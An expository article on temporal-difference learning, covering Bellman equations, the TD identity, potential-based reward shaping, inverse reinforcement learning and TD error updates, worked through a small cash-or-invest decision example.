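# Temporal-difference learning: what experienced utility and the value of the next state reveal about the value of an action

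## Background: utility over time and the value of an action

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods for estimating the long-run value of actions from experience, one period at a time. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents who choose repeatedly and receive a numerical reward, or utility, after each choice. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists also use it to model how people and animals learn. Estimating an action's value is difficult because each choice brings some utility immediately and also changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. The utility observed right after a choice is therefore only part of that choice's value, and the rest arrives later, mixed with the effects of other choices and of chance.

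In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to calculate the best course of action for an agent that has a complete description of its world. Temporal-difference methods, which were developed later, use Bellman's equations but do not require that description.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions available in each state. Taking action a in state s yields a flow utility u(s,a), the utility of that single period, and moves the agent to a successor state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of next period's value relative to this period's utility.

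"Flow utility" is the economists' term. Ilut and Valchev (2024) use it in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, in a model of people who learn from the utility they experience. Machine-learning texts call the same quantity reward and write it as r, and they write the discount factor as γ. If flow utility varies at random around an average that depends only on the state and the action, u(s,a) stands for that average.

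The name Markov refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a restriction on the state more than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a firm's sales depend on last month's advertising, the state has to include that advertising.

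For example, an agent begins in a state called Start and can either take a sure payment or make a risky investment. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Flow utility | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cash | 5 | The process ends |
| Start | Invest | 1 | Good or Bad, with probability 1/2 each |
| Good | Sell | 10 | The process ends |
| Good | Wait | 4 | The process ends |
| Bad | (one action only) | 0 | The process ends |

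Once a process has ended, no more utility accrues, so the value from then on is zero. Sutton and Barto represent an ending as a state that leads only to itself and yields no utility, which lets the same formulas cover both finite and endless processes.

### Returns, discounting and policies

The return is the discounted sum of the flow utilities that the agent actually receives from some moment on:

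G(t) = u(t) + β u(t+1) + β² u(t+2) + …

An agent that invests, reaches Good and sells has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the investment leads to Bad, the return is 1.

Discounting can have an economic meaning. In the QuantEcon lecture *Inventory Management via Q-Learning*, a manager decides how much stock to order, and the discount factor β equals 1/(1 + the interest rate), so the return is the present value of the firm's profits. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A payoff of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1/(1−β), which is 10 when β is 0.9. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1−β) the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead utility still matters, and when β is 0, only present utility counts.

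Much of what follows depends on a simple property of the return. Everything after the first term is itself a return, one period later and multiplied by β:

G(t) = u(t) + β G(t+1)

A policy is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Once the policy is fixed, the return from a given state depends only on chance. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q(s,a) is defined even if the policy never chooses a in s, so it can measure the value of departing from the policy for a single action.

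Suppose the agent in the example tosses a fair coin whenever it has two actions. Then V(Good) is 7, the average of 10 and 4, and V(Bad) is 0. Investing leads to these states equally often, so the average value of the next state is 3.5, and Q(Start, Invest) = 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. Q(Start, Cash) is 5, so an agent that will toss a coin in Good should take the cash.

### The Bellman equations

Averaging both sides of the relation between successive returns gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

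Q(s,a) = u(s,a) + β E[V(s')], where V(s') = Σ π(a'|s') Q(s',a')

Here E denotes the average over successor states with weights P(s'|s,a), and the sum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The value of an action is the utility it brings this period plus the average discounted value of the next state. Each pair of state and action has one such equation. The equations are linear, so anyone who has the flow utilities and the transition probabilities can solve them by ordinary algebra.

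The other Bellman equation concerns the best policy. It is not obvious that there is a single best one, since one policy might do better from some states and worse from others. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, however, at least one policy does as well as any other from every state at once. Its values are V* and Q*. Several policies may tie for best, but they all share these values, which satisfy

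Q*(s,a) = u(s,a) + β E[max Q*(s',a')]

where the maximum runs over the actions a' in the successor state. The only change from the equation for a fixed policy is that the best available action takes the place of the policy's mixture of actions. The largest Q*(s,a) in a state is V*(s). QuantEcon's *Markov Decision Processes* describes the gain as the reduction of a problem with an infinite horizon to one with two periods, the present and the future.

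In the example the best action in Good is to sell, so V*(Good) = 10, while V*(Bad) = 0. The expected value of the successor to Invest is therefore 5, and

Q*(Start, Invest) = 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

against 5 for Cash. The best policy is to invest and, if the investment turns out well, to sell. The margin is thin. For a general discount factor Invest is worth 1 + 5β, which exceeds 5 only when β is above 0.8. And half the time the agent that invests ends up with a return of 1, having given up a certain 5. Q* ranks actions by their average return and is silent about the spread.

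### Why there is exactly one solution

The equation for Q* has Q* on both sides. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, note that the corresponding equation for V* might look circular but is well defined. This is because β is below 1.

If d is the largest gap between two tables of candidate action values at any state and action, then putting each table into the right-hand side of the equation produces two new tables that differ by at most βd. The flow utilities are the same in both new tables, so they cancel when one table is subtracted from the other. In any successor state, the maximum values in the two original tables differ by at most d, because no pair of corresponding entries differs by more than d. Averaging over successor states cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by β narrows it to at most βd.

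Now suppose both original tables were solutions. The step would leave each of them unchanged, so the gap would still be d, and d could be no larger than βd. Since β is below 1, d must be zero, so the two tables are the same. A similar argument shows that a solution exists and that we can find it by starting from any table and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, the largest error is at most βᵏ times its initial value.

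The shrinkage is easiest to see in a process with one state and one action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With β = 0.9, the action's value is 10. From an initial guess of 0, the successive estimates are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the error falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. With β = 1, the equation would be Q = 1 + Q, which has no solution. If the reward were 0 instead, it would be Q = Q, which any number solves. However, Sutton and Barto note that the values of a fixed policy still exist and are unique at β = 1 if the process is certain to end from every state.

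### Why action values are the useful ones

An agent cannot choose an action from state values alone. In Start, an agent that has learned V*(Good) = 10 and V*(Bad) = 0 still needs to know each action's flow utility and the probability that it leads to Good. If Invest led to Good with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would be worth 4.6 and Cash would be the better choice. To act on V*, the agent has to look one step ahead using a model of the transition probabilities and flow utilities.

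With Q*, the agent compares 5.5 with 5 and invests. Sutton and Barto describe the action-value function as a cache of the results of all these one-step searches. The agent does not need to know anything about successor states or their probabilities, because the action values are already averages over them. For Watkins and Dayan, the point of learning action values is that the agent can then easily decide what is best.

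Action values are convenient, but there are more of them than state values, five compared with three in the example, and far more where each state offers many actions. They also become outdated together. If the chance of reaching Good falls, an agent with a model can change one probability and recalculate, but an agent with only a table of action values can't, because the table doesn't show which part of the 5.5 came from that probability.

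### Calculating values and learning them

Dynamic programming algorithms compute optimal values from a complete model. If every path ends after a few steps, as in the example, one can work backwards from the last choices to the first. If the agent can revisit states, there is no last choice to start from, so value iteration instead applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly, as in the uniqueness argument, until the values converge. Policy iteration alternates between computing the values of the current policy and changing the policy to take the highest-valued action in each state.

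Value iteration needs more rounds to reach a given accuracy as the effective horizon grows, but Chen and colleagues show that the number of rounds has a bound that does not depend on the number of states. In QuantEcon's inventory problem, with room for 20 units of stock and β = 0.98, the calculation took 623 rounds before successive estimates differed by less than a millionth. The work in each round does grow with the number of states, and can become impractical. Backgammon's rules are easy to write down, but the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018.

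More often the obstacle is that the agent has no model. Ilut and Valchev find it odd that standard economic models assume people know the optimal policy and its values, when economists themselves have trouble computing them. Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, came to the problem from the study of animals. In the memoir *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls finding Markov decision processes in a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus, which assumed that the entire process was known. Watkins wondered what a small animal inside such a process could learn, meeting one state at a time, and how much it would have to remember. Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that such an agent carries out incrementally.

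The learner uses a record of each period's state, action, flow utility and successor state. A model-based learner estimates the flow utilities and transition probabilities from this record, then applies dynamic programming to the estimates. A model-free learner adjusts its value estimates directly, without estimating a model. The manager in QuantEcon's inventory problem can learn in this second way from the stock on hand, the order placed, the resulting profit and the next stock level. The manager must also know the discount factor, but not the distribution of demand or the cost parameters.

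Model-free learning saves memory because it does not store a full table of transition probabilities, which has an entry for every combination of state, action and successor. On present evidence, however, it does not make the best use of data. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods reach the best possible accuracy for a given number of observations in all three data-gathering settings they study, while standard forms of Q-learning fall short in some regimes. It is an open question whether any model-free method can match model-based methods throughout while still using less memory.

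Learners with and without a model can both settle on the wrong action if they trust estimates based on little data, so both have to keep trying actions that look inferior. An older criticism of estimated models is that they mislead when data are scarce. Watkins and Dayan warn that an agent does very badly early on if it treats its estimated model as the truth when choosing actions. Suppose the agent in the example has invested once and landed in Bad. Its estimated model now gives Bad a probability of 1, which makes Invest worth 1, so the agent takes the cash from then on and never discovers its mistake. A model-free learner that always took the action with the highest estimate could get stuck in the same way.

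A model-free learner also has to estimate the value of investing, 5.5, without ever observing it. Each time it invests, it observes a flow utility of 1 and whether it has landed in Good or Bad. Even the return from investing is never 5.5, since under the best policy it is always either 10 or 1. The Bellman equation, rearranged so that the flow utility stands alone on one side, relates the observed 1 to the value of 5.5.

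## What one period's utility reveals about action values

Subtracting the average discounted value of the next state from both sides of the Bellman equation leaves the flow utility on its own:

u(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s')]

This equation is the temporal-difference identity. Its right-hand side is the difference between values at two successive times: the value of the action the agent has just taken and the average discounted value of the state in which it will choose next. An agent that has just received utility knows the left-hand side and can check whether its beliefs about the right-hand side agree. Ilut and Valchev base their account of learning from experience on this identity.

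In the running example, Invest has a value of 5.5 under the best policy and its successors have an average value of 5, so the difference is 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 1. If the agent instead tosses a coin in Good, the values are 4.15 and 3.5, and 4.15 − 0.9 × 3.5 is again 1. Investing yields a utility of 1 whatever the agent plans to do afterwards, so the same observation gives information about the values of every policy.

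### What the identity assumes

The algebra takes one line, but it relies on premises about utility, the state, the environment and the policy, any of which can be false.

The return is a sum in which each period's utility depends only on that period's state and action. Habit formation violates this assumption. Suppose a person's enjoyment of consumption equals the amount consumed minus half of last period's amount, and the state records only the person's wealth. Consuming 10 yields a utility of 10 if the person consumed nothing last period and 5 if they consumed 10. The same state and action can then yield two different utilities, and the single number Q(s,a) − βE[V(s')] cannot equal both. The usual fix is to add last period's consumption to the state. This restores the identity, but the agent has more values to learn.

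Attitudes to risk can cause a similar problem. If a cautious investor judges each outcome by the square root of the total return, Cash scores √5, or about 2.24, while Invest scores the average of √10 and √1, or about 2.08. The investor takes the cash, although Q* ranks Invest higher. How much another 10 is worth to this investor depends on the total already received, so the state generally has to include that total.

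The Markov assumption fails when the state leaves out something relevant. Suppose that Invest leads to Good with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.2 in a slump, that booms and slumps are equally common and tend to persist, and that the agent cannot tell them apart. Investing is worth 8.2 in a boom and 2.8 in a slump. An agent with a single entry for investing in Start can at best learn the average, 5.5, and will keep investing through slumps, when cash is worth more. The identity also gives the wrong utility within each condition. In a boom, the expected value of the next state is 8, so the identity gives 5.5 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.7 instead of 1. Outside observers often face this problem even when the agent does not. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists who estimate models of choice assume they see only part of the state a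 person acts on. A person who always takes the best action can then appear to choose at random.

The identity also uses the same table of values for today and next period, so the environment has to be stable. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005) use this stationarity assumption in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* to relate one return to the next. If the government announces a tax that will halve the proceeds of selling from next period on, investing today is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. Subtracting the old successor values gives 3.25 − 4.5 = −1.25, while subtracting next period's values gives the correct utility, 3.25 − 2.25 = 1. An agent can therefore handle a change that follows a known schedule by making the date part of the state. After an unexpected change, its table still holds values for the old environment.

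Finally, Q and V must refer to the same later policy. Combining the value of Invest under the best policy with the successor values of the coin-tossing agent gives 5.5 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 2.35, a utility that neither agent receives. A learner is prone to this error because it does not yet know the best policy. Ilut and Valchev's agent has beliefs about action values but no separate beliefs about the best policy, so it evaluates a new state by the action that its current estimates rank highest. If those estimates wrongly favour Wait in Good, the agent uses a value of 4 instead of 10 and gets 5.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.7, even with the correct values of Invest and Wait. The mismatch disappears once the agent ranks the actions correctly, even if its value estimates are still wrong.

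### Differences and levels

Even when every premise holds, one utility places only a loose constraint on the values. An agent that knows the odds of reaching Good and Bad, and receives 1 for investing, learns that

Q(Start, Invest) − 0.45 × [V(Good) + V(Bad)] = 1

The true values of 5.5, 10 and 0 satisfy this equation. So do values of 1 for Invest and 0 for each successor, 10 for all three, or 100 for Invest and 110 for each successor. The observation fixes a difference between values now and values later, but infinitely many sets of values are compatible with it.

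Engel and colleagues count the equations and unknowns along a path. Each transition gives one utility and so one equation, but a path of t transitions passes through t + 1 states, so there is one more unknown value than there are equations. If the path reaches a terminal state, whose value is zero, the two counts match, and apart from noise the equations have exactly one solution. The agent can find it by applying the identity backward from the end, one step at a time. In the example, four of the five actions end the process, so their values equal their utilities. Once the agent knows that Good is worth 10 and Bad is worth 0, it can work back to 5.5 for Invest.

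Without discounting, only the ending can determine the level of the values. When β is 1, adding the same number to every value leaves the right-hand side of the identity unchanged. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, study undiscounted problems in which Q* is unique only once they fix the value of the goal state at zero. When β is below 1, adding C to every value creates a mismatch of (1−β)C between the two sides. Rawat and Rust point out that this mismatch can be small even when C is large. With β = 0.99, an error of 10 in every value produces a mismatch of only 0.1. Such an error does not affect choices, because it does not change which action is best.

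A unique solution also requires an equation for every state and action. Suppose that the agent in the example has tried everything except Sell. It has always waited in Good, so it knows that Cash is worth 5, Wait 4 and the action in Bad 0. If x is the unknown value of selling, the remaining equation is

Q(Start, Invest) = 1 + 0.45 × max(x, 4)

Every x is compatible with what the agent has seen. If x is at most 4, Invest is worth 2.8, and if x is 10, Invest is worth 5.5. Investing beats taking the cash only if x exceeds about 8.9, so the best choice in Start depends on the value of an untried action in another state. More experience of the same kind will not reveal x. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) describes this as the general situation under incomplete exploration, where infinitely many tables typically satisfy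 the Bellman equations the agent has observed. Choosing among them requires something besides the data, such as a prior belief about untried actions.

### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large class of changes to utility that alter action values without changing their ranking. They studied reward shaping, which adds bonuses to flow utility to guide a learner towards its goal. Poorly chosen bonuses can change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 work on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to drive in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

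Ng and colleagues avoid such loops by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s' then earns the bonus

F(s,s') = β Φ(s') − Φ(s)

An agent generally receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving back. Without discounting, the bonuses and penalties around a full circle sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going around it.

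The proof is short. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q*, and adding and subtracting βΦ(s') inside the average, gives

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = u(s,a) + E[F(s,s')] + β E[max(Q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the bonuses, and Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) solves it. The equation has only one solution, so these are the new optimal action values. The bonuses subtract the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions is unchanged. Klassen adds that the values of any fixed policy shift in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy for the problem with the bonuses is nearly optimal for the original one.

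The potential can be any function of the state. An instructive choice is V* itself, which is 5.5 in Start, 10 in Good and 0 in Bad:

| State | Action | Flow utility | Q* | Shaped flow utility | Shaped Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cash | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Start | Invest | 1 | 5.5 | 0 on average | 0 |
| Good | Sell | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Wait | 4 | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Bad | (one action only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

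Invest still beats Cash by 0.5, and Sell still beats Wait by 6. Every state now has a value of zero, so the average utility of the present period is enough to rank the actions. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, which credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, call this property remarkable. Supplying this potential requires knowing V* already, but Klassen concludes that a rough estimate of V* may make a good potential. In a maze, for example, the estimate might come from the distance to the goal.

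A nonzero potential at the ending can change the ranking of actions. Suppose the ending has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero, so that any action that ends the process earns an extra 9. Cash is then worth 14. Invest leads to states worth 19 and 9, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6. Cash now ranks above Invest, reversing their order, because the bonus for Invest arrives one period later and is discounted. Setting the potential of the ending to zero prevents this.

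Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only bonuses based on a potential are sure to preserve the best policy.

Such bonuses have the same effect on learning as different initial action values. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a Q-learning agent that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its action values in state s. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between action values within a state, as they do under almost all the rules in use.

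### One successor in place of the average

An agent without a model cannot calculate the average over successor states, but it does know which successor it reached. Ilut and Valchev follow common practice in machine learning and put the value of that one state in place of the average:

u(s,a) ≈ Q(s,a) − β V(s')

With the true values, the right-hand side for Invest is 5.5 − 9 = −3.5 after Good and 5.5 − 0 = 5.5 after Bad. The agent receives 1 in both cases, so the approximation is wrong each time. But −3.5 and 5.5 are equally likely, so the right-hand side is 1 on average, which matches what the agent receives.

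Adding a noise term makes the equation exact:

u(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β V(s') + β (V(s') − E[V(s')])

The last term is 4.5 after Good and −4.5 after Bad. Its mean is zero and its variance is β²Var(V(s')), or 0.81 × 25 = 20.25 in the example. All of this noise comes from the transition, since the utility of investing does not vary. The noise would vanish if Good and Bad were worth the same, or if the agent did not care about the future. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that their 2003 model was strictly correct only for deterministic transitions or a discount factor of zero, and they designed its successor to allow for this randomness.

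The agent needs to detect that Invest is better than Cash by only 0.5, but the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. Even an agent that already knew the values of Good and Bad would have to invest 81 times before the standard error of its average fell to 0.5.

The order of operations also matters when the agent measures how well a table fits its experience. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that a single sampled successor gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but that squaring the discrepancy makes the estimate biased. For the true values in the example, the average discrepancy is zero, but the average squared discrepancy is 20.25. Minimising the squared discrepancy can therefore lead the agent to reject the true values in favour of a table that gives the possible successors more similar values than they really have.

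One period's utility omits βE[V(s')], the discounted expected value of the next state, so averaging it over many periods does not generally give Q. For Invest, the average flow utility is 1 and the omitted term is 4.5, which makes Q 5.5. For Cash, the omitted term is zero, so the average and Q are both 5. An agent that ranks actions by their average flow utility will therefore prefer Cash however much data it collects, even though Invest has the higher value. Ho and colleagues contrast this with the bandit problem, in which present choices do not affect later opportunities and each payoff is a noisy measurement of an action's value. For longer problems, they build their likelihood on the Bellman equation instead.

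The sum u + βV(s') would be a noisy measurement of Q. It is 10 after Good and 1 after Bad, and averages 5.5. But to calculate it, the agent needs V(s'), which it is also trying to learn.

### Inferring utility from choices

Economists and engineers who study other people's decisions often see the states and actions but not the utilities, so they use the identity in reverse. In any table of action values, each entry minus the discounted average of the best entries in the successor states gives a flow utility. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the contraction argument to show that the original table is the unique Q* for that utility. For example, if the entry for Invest were 6 instead of 5.5, the implied utility of investing would be 1.5. *SequenceMatch* (2023) proves that utilities and action values correspond one to one for a fixed policy, in a version of the problem that also rewards randomness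 in the agent's choices.

An observer can also solve for the transition probabilities. If Invest yields a utility of 1 and has a value of 5.5, and its two possible successors have values of 10 (Good) and 0, then 5.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 10p, so the probability p of reaching Good is 1/2. With three possible successors, one equation would not be enough. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, obtain more equations from agents that have learned action values for several goals. In a simulated building with four rooms, they recovered the transition probabilities almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic, from four when wind disturbed it, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

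An observer can't see people's action values or utilities, so inference about them has to begin with their choices. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided when to replace each bus's engine. Rust's method searches for the costs under which Zurcher's decisions are most probable. An outer loop proposes a set of costs, and an inner loop solves the Bellman equation for those costs and calculates the probability of his decisions.

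To give decisions probabilities, Rust's approach, known as dynamic discrete choice, adds to each action's utility a random shock that the decision-maker sees but the analyst does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The difference in value between two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) credits Hotz and Miller (1993) with using this relation to estimate utility without solving the Bellman equation again for each proposed utility function.

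Suppose that many people face the choices in the example, with shocks of this kind on a scale of 1. About 62 per cent of them invest, and the logarithm of 62/38 is about 0.5, the gap between Invest and Cash. In Good, about 99.75 per cent sell, which implies a gap of 6 between Sell and Wait. To get from these gaps to utilities, the analyst needs a level in each state. If the analyst knows that Cash pays 5, Wait pays 4 and Bad pays nothing, then Sell must be worth 10 and Invest 5.5, and the identity gives 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 1 as the utility of investing. (The shocks alter these values only in the third decimal place.)

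If the analyst does not know the utility of Wait and sets it to zero for convenience, Sell appears to be worth 6, and the implied utility of investing is 5.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. These utilities explain the observed choices as well as the original ones do, because they are the original utilities after shaping with a potential of 4 in Good and zero elsewhere. Van der Laan and colleagues state the general result that, under this model, two utility functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by c(s) − βE[c(s')] for some function c of the state. This difference is the shaping bonus with its sign reversed, so the changes that leave a learner's best policy intact are also the ones an analyst cannot detect.

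The ambiguity affects only some uses of the estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues show that behaviour alone identifies the difference in value between two policies in the same environment, because such a shift changes both values equally. Predictions about a different environment are less reliable. If the chance of reaching Good falls to 0.4, the true utilities give Invest a value of 4.6 and predict that about 40 per cent of people will invest. The utilities based on the convenient zero give it a value of 4.96 and predict 49 per cent.

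Researchers often estimate preferences in order to make such predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated consumers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and then simulated alternatives with little historical precedent. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax made most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

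Machine-learning researchers call the same inference inverse reinforcement learning, and they often use it to find a reward function for training an artificial agent. Rawat and Rust's largest example comes from Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. In a common version of the method, researchers explain random-looking choices as a taste for variety, which they model as a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, whereas economists attribute such choices to hidden shocks. Kang proves that the two accounts lead to the same equations when their scales match, so no record of states, actions and successor states can distinguish them.

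Some recent methods apply the identity almost literally. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first estimates action values and state values from demonstrations, setting their level by the fact that an absorbing state has value zero. It then calculates Q(s,a) − βV(s') for each recorded transition and trains a neural network to predict the result from the state and action alone. For Invest, the training targets would be −3.5 about half the time and 5.5 the other half, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 1.

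All these inferences depend on the discount factor. An analyst who assumed β = 0 in the example would conclude that investing yields an immediate utility of 5.5, and would explain the choice to invest without reference to the future. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because identifying it from choices requires additional assumptions or information. Rust made one such assumption, a simple formula for how maintenance costs rise with mileage, so he could test whether Zurcher was myopic. *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* repeated the six main tests after resolving discrepancies in how the original study and later archives had processed the data. The cost estimates changed modestly, and the tests' p-values stayed essentially the same.

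## The temporal-difference error and how it corrects an estimate

An agent that is still learning can put its current estimates into the temporal-difference identity and see how far the two sides disagree. The disagreement is the temporal-difference error:

δ = u + β V(s') − Q(s,a)

Here V and Q are estimates, and s' is the state that the agent actually reached. The first two terms, u + βV(s'), form the target: the utility of the period plus the discounted estimate for the state that followed. If δ is positive, the period went better than the old estimate implied. The agent then moves that estimate part of the way towards the target:

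Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the target replaces the estimate entirely, and with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 90% old estimate and 10% target. The agent can make this correction one period after acting, as soon as it knows u and s'.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, the forecaster should raise the prediction for days like Monday, without waiting for Saturday. The example has no discounting and no utility before Saturday, so δ is the change in the forecast.

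### The rule for a fixed policy

If the agent follows one policy and wants only its state values, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [u + β V(s') − V(s)]

For action values, the agent needs a value for the successor state, and it can get one from the action values there. One way is to use the action a' that the policy actually picks next:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [u + β Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

This rule is called Sarsa, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses. The agent can also average the action values in s', weighted by the policy's probabilities, which Sutton and Barto call Expected Sarsa. When the coin-tossing agent invests and reaches Good, the Sarsa target is 1 + 9 = 10 if the coin then picks Sell and 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 if it picks Wait. The Expected Sarsa target is 7.3 either way, so the coin toss adds no noise to it. Q-learning uses the largest action value in s'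 and estimates the values of the best policy.

Now suppose that the agent always sells in Good. It has the correct successor values, 10 for Good and 0 for Bad, but its estimate for Invest is 2 instead of 5.5. If it invests and reaches Good,

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 8

and if it reaches Bad,

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1

With α = 0.1, the estimate becomes 2.8 in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so half the time the correction goes the wrong way. But the average of 8 and −1 is 3.5, which is the gap between 2 and 5.5, so each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average. After 20 visits, the expected gap is about 0.4.

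### Bootstrapping

The average δ equals the gap only because the successor values are correct. If the agent thought Good was worth 4, the average target would be 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the estimate for Invest would settle around 2.8 until the estimate for Good improved. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another. Sutton and Barto describe it as learning "a guess from a guess". Sutton thought it might be the reason temporal-difference methods are efficient, but also that it makes them hard to analyse and trust.

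The ending keeps the guesses in the example from being circular. The agent knows that nothing follows a sale, so the target for Sell is the utility of 10, with no estimate in it. Once the estimate for Sell is right, the target for Invest is right on average. In a process that never ends, discounting prevents the circularity, because every target contains some experienced utility and gives the estimate in it a weight of only β.

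The rule changes only the earlier estimate, the one for Invest. Arriving in Good after a low estimate for Invest is no evidence that Good is worth less than 10, so it would be a mistake to shrink a δ of 8 by lowering the estimate for Good. The evidence about Good comes from what happens after it.

### How information moves backwards

Suppose instead that all the estimates start at zero and α is 0.1. The agent invests four times, reaching Good, Good, Bad and Good, and it sells whenever it can.

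| Visit | State reached | δ for Invest | New estimate for Invest | δ for Sell | New estimate for Sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Good | 1.8 | 0.28 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Bad | 0.72 | 0.35 | none | 1.9 |
| 4 | Good | 2.36 | 0.59 | 8.1 | 2.71 |

On the first visit, the agent updates its estimate for Invest before it has ever sold anything, so that estimate reflects only the utility of 1. The payoff of 10 first changes the estimate for Sell, then affects the estimate for Invest on the second visit, when the target includes 0.9 × 1. On the third visit, the estimate for Invest rises even though the investment fails, because it is still below the utility of 1 that investing always yields.

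The delay is easier to see in a longer chain. Let n states follow one another in a fixed order, with a utility of 10 on leaving the last state and zero before that. The first pass changes only the estimate for the last state. Each later pass extends the changes back by one state, so the estimate for the first state does not change until pass n. If α = 1, all the estimates are right after that pass, because nothing in this chain is random.

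With a smaller step, the reward first affects the first state's estimate on the same pass as with a larger one, but the effect is very small. With ten states, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the first state is worth about 3.9, but its estimate after ten passes is less than a billionth. Each update corrects only a tenth of the difference, so the delay grows to roughly n/α passes. After 100 passes the estimate is about 2.1, a little over half of the true value.

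Sutton and Barto show the same effect in a random walk over five states in a row, A to E. The walker starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability, receiving 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. All the estimates start at 0.5, so moves between neighbouring states initially produce no error. In the run they plot, the first walk changes only the estimate for A, so it must have ended on the left. The final error was δ = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for A fell to 0.45.

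An agent that records each sequence can avoid the delay by replaying it from the end. It corrects the last estimate, then moves the one before it towards the corrected value, and so on, so the final payoff reaches the first estimate in a single pass. Sutton recommends this for learning from an existing database. However, the agent has to store the whole sequence and can learn nothing until it is over.

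### Step sizes and noise

Even when the estimates are correct, δ can be nonzero because the transition is random. With α = 0.1, an error of 4.5 or −4.5 moves a correct estimate for Invest to 5.95 or 5.05. Later visits tend to move it back toward 5.5, but they also add noise. In the long run, the estimate's variance is α/(2−α) times the variance of the target. For Invest, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.03, twice the difference in value between Invest and Cash. The agent will therefore often rank Cash first, however long it has been learning.

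A step of 0.01 cuts the standard deviation to about 0.32, but the agent takes 69 visits to halve an initial gap, compared with seven for a step of 0.1. The agent can shrink the step over time to learn quickly at first and precisely later. If it uses a step of 1/n on the nth visit to a state and action, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far. With correct successor values, this average approaches 5.5 by the law of large numbers.

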